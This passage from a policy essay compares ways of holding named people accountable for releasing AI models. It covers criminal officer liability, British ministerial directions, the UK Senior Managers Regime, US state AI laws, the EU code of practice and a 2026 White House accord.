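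The penalty can also include prison. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company caused almost 2,000 reported cases of salmonella illness. The company's owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, who ran its operations, pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but a judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences 2–1 in 2016, and one judge in the majority did so because he considered the DeCosters negligent.

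Prosecutors bring few such cases, but a conviction's consequences can outlast the sentence. After three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty in 2007 over the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, the US health department barred them for years from doing business with federal health programs.

If lawmakers extended the doctrine to AI releases, a chief executive could not use the committee's approval as a defense, because an officer who is free to reject advice is never powerless to hold a model back. The officer would be as exposed to prosecution after following bad advice as after overriding good advice, and so would have a strong reason to find out whether the advice was good. But the doctrine applies only where there is a criminal law to enforce, and the state AI laws provide only for civil penalties.

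### Written orders from ministers

The British government has a procedure for overriding an accountable official. The most senior official in a department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The accounting officer must consider whether a proposal is within the department's legal powers and budget, meets standards of public conduct, offers value for money and is feasible. If the proposal fails one of these tests and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask the minister for a written order, known as a ministerial direction.

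The official then carries out the order, and the minister becomes responsible for the decision. Copies of their letters go to the Treasury and to the head of the National Audit Office, who informs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The department also normally publishes the letters, unless there is a strong reason to keep them secret.

In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he lacked the evidence to call a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda good value for money. The savings depended on how many people the plan would deter from crossing the English Channel, and nobody could predict that number. Patel replied that uncertainty was no reason to wait and ordered him to proceed. Both letters were public within days. The next government canceled the plan in 2024 and put the cost at about £700 million. Rycroft's doubts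 look reasonable in hindsight, although legal challenges kept the plan from being properly tested.

A minister's direction to an official does not make an unlawful decision lawful. In 1991 the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered Tim Lankester, the official in charge of overseas aid, to fund a dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia that Lankester considered a very bad use of aid money. Their exchange stayed private for about two years. In 1994 the High Court ruled the funding unlawful because the project was so uneconomic.

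Ministers across the British government have issued only roughly 100 directions since 1990, according to the Institute for Government, a British research organization. The number may be low because ministers drop weak proposals when an official threatens to ask for a direction, but also because officials keep quiet. The National Audit Office warned in 2016 that accounting officers lacked the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could damage their careers.

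Under this procedure, the person who gives the order is responsible for the override. The official can pass on the responsibility only by objecting, so silence is risky. By contrast, the engineers who stayed silent when NASA asked for objections the night before the Challenger launch had no formal duty to speak.

An AI developer could adopt the procedure with one adjustment. At OpenAI the chief executive already makes the decision, and would remain responsible for the release with or without a written order. The order would stop the chief executive from implying that the advisers had agreed, and it would make the chair of the Safety Advisory Group responsible for any recommendation the chair had not objected to in writing. The board's safety committee could receive the letters before the release, and the company could publish them later with dangerous technical details removed.

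| Regime | Who answers | What they must do | Defense or way out | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A manager for each part of the business | Prevent breaches of the rules | Reasonable steps | Many investigations, few fines |
| EU Qualified Person | A certified specialist | Certify each batch | Reliance on a sound quality system | Unknown across the EU |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Any officer with enough authority | Prevent or correct violations | Powerlessness | Rare prosecutions |
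| UK ministerial directions | The accounting officer, then the minister | Object to spending that fails a test | A written order | About 100 since 1990 |

### Whether naming someone changes behavior

When the PRA evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on behavior. The firms were answering their own regulator, so this is weak evidence. TSB's IT migration went wrong two years after the regime began, even though the bank had already mapped everyone's responsibilities.

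Better evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, compares banks whose managers married before new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors with banks whose managers married afterward. Managers who married afterward had less to lose if their banks failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability seems to have made bankers more careful, and the study found no sign that reducing it increased local investment. But those bankers risked much of their families' wealth, whereas Abarca lost about five weeks' pay.

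Liability can also make people too careful. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly heart patients in US states that limited malpractice claims against doctors. Hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% without a substantial increase in deaths or complications, which suggests that doctors had been ordering care mainly to avoid being sued. The equivalent in AI would be officers delaying a release to protect themselves, for example by adding a month of testing that nobody expects to change the decision.

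Suppose the cost ratio *k* should be 10, but the officer considers only the company's losses and sets it at 4. The officer would then release models with up to a 20% chance of being unsafe, when the cutoff should be 9.1%. A personal penalty for each wrongful release would correct this exactly if it felt to the officer like 6 more units of loss. If it felt like 15 more units, the cutoff would fall to 5%, and the officer would wrongly hold back a model with a 7% chance of being unsafe.

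A reasonable-steps defense avoids that problem, because a careful officer no longer expects a penalty after an honest mistake. But the officer then goes back to the 20% cutoff, unless the regulator considers it unreasonable to ignore harm outside the company. So a regulator of AI releases would have to examine both how much testing officers ordered and how they weighed the public's losses.

Banks have complained that the regime makes it harder to recruit senior people, especially from abroad. There is little systematic evidence on how many candidates it puts off, but the wait for approval is a real drawback. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to roughly halve the regime's burden on firms. The changes would require advance approval for fewer roles, cut the deadline for deciding on applications from three months to two, and give firms more time to cover an unexpected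 absence. They would keep the reasonable-steps test.

### Whom the state AI laws bind

None of the three main US state laws on advanced AI makes a named individual responsible for a release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws place the heaviest duties on large developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

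An override can therefore break these laws if it also breaks the company's own rules. If a company's framework forbids releasing a model without adequate safeguards and the chief executive releases one that clearly lacks them, the state attorney general can sue the company, but not the chief executive, for a civil penalty. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, while Abarca's fine was a far larger share of his pay.

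The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to give the state the names of three people, whose only role is to receive inquiries from officials. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but it doesn't have to name the person who approves its releases. The law's definition of a "person" includes individuals, but this doesn't cover an employee who makes a decision for a company. The inclusion of individuals would matter only if someone trained a model covered by the law as an individual and had the revenue of a large developer.

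Illinois comes closer with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could reasonably ask whether those people had objected to a release and what happened next. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

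The Illinois law also lets advisers alert directors without going through the chief executive. Employees who assess the most serious risks can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, through an internal process. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could inform directors of a dangerous override even if the company's own rules didn't require anyone to do so, though the quarterly report might arrive long after the release.

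All three laws prohibit materially false statements about how a large developer follows its framework, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it claimed that its safety committee had supported a release the committee had opposed, but it could still say nothing about the committee.

### The EU code and OpenAI's two companies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the state laws in dividing up responsibility. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, asks them to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

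- oversight, to a committee of the board or a similar body
- ownership of the risks, to executives such as the head of research or the head of product
- support and monitoring, to an executive who doesn't also run the work that creates the risks
- assurance that the system works, to someone such as the head of internal audit

The code assigns these duties to positions, and each company chooses who fills them. It doesn't specify who decides if the executive who owns a risk wants to release a model and the executive who monitors that risk objects. The company pays any fine under the AI Act, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

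OpenAI designates legal entities instead of people, naming OpenAI OpCo LLC for the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks of OpenAI's most advanced models for EU purposes. The published framework doesn't name the executives who own or monitor those risks, though it is only a summary of the document the code requires. The framework also leaves open whether the Irish directors could keep a model out of Europe after the chief executive had approved it.

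| Rule | Whom it binds | The closest it comes to naming a decider | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Governance practices that the company must describe | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Contacts for official inquiries | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | An audit of senior staff's powers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
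| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Executive positions that own and monitor risks | None of its own, but fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Six companies | A committee of the board | None |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Compliance is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls.

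Under the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the board committee is to "receive reports" from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and to make sure that the company fixes any problems. This could improve on OpenAI's earlier arrangement, in which the directors heard about safety tests mainly from company leadership. It is harder for a chief executive to filter findings that an outside auditor reports directly to the committee.

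But the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

It also doesn't mention release decisions or the people who make them. The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company's rules let the chief executive overrule the safety advisers, then an override is part of what was intended, and an auditor could give the company a clean report without mentioning the override.
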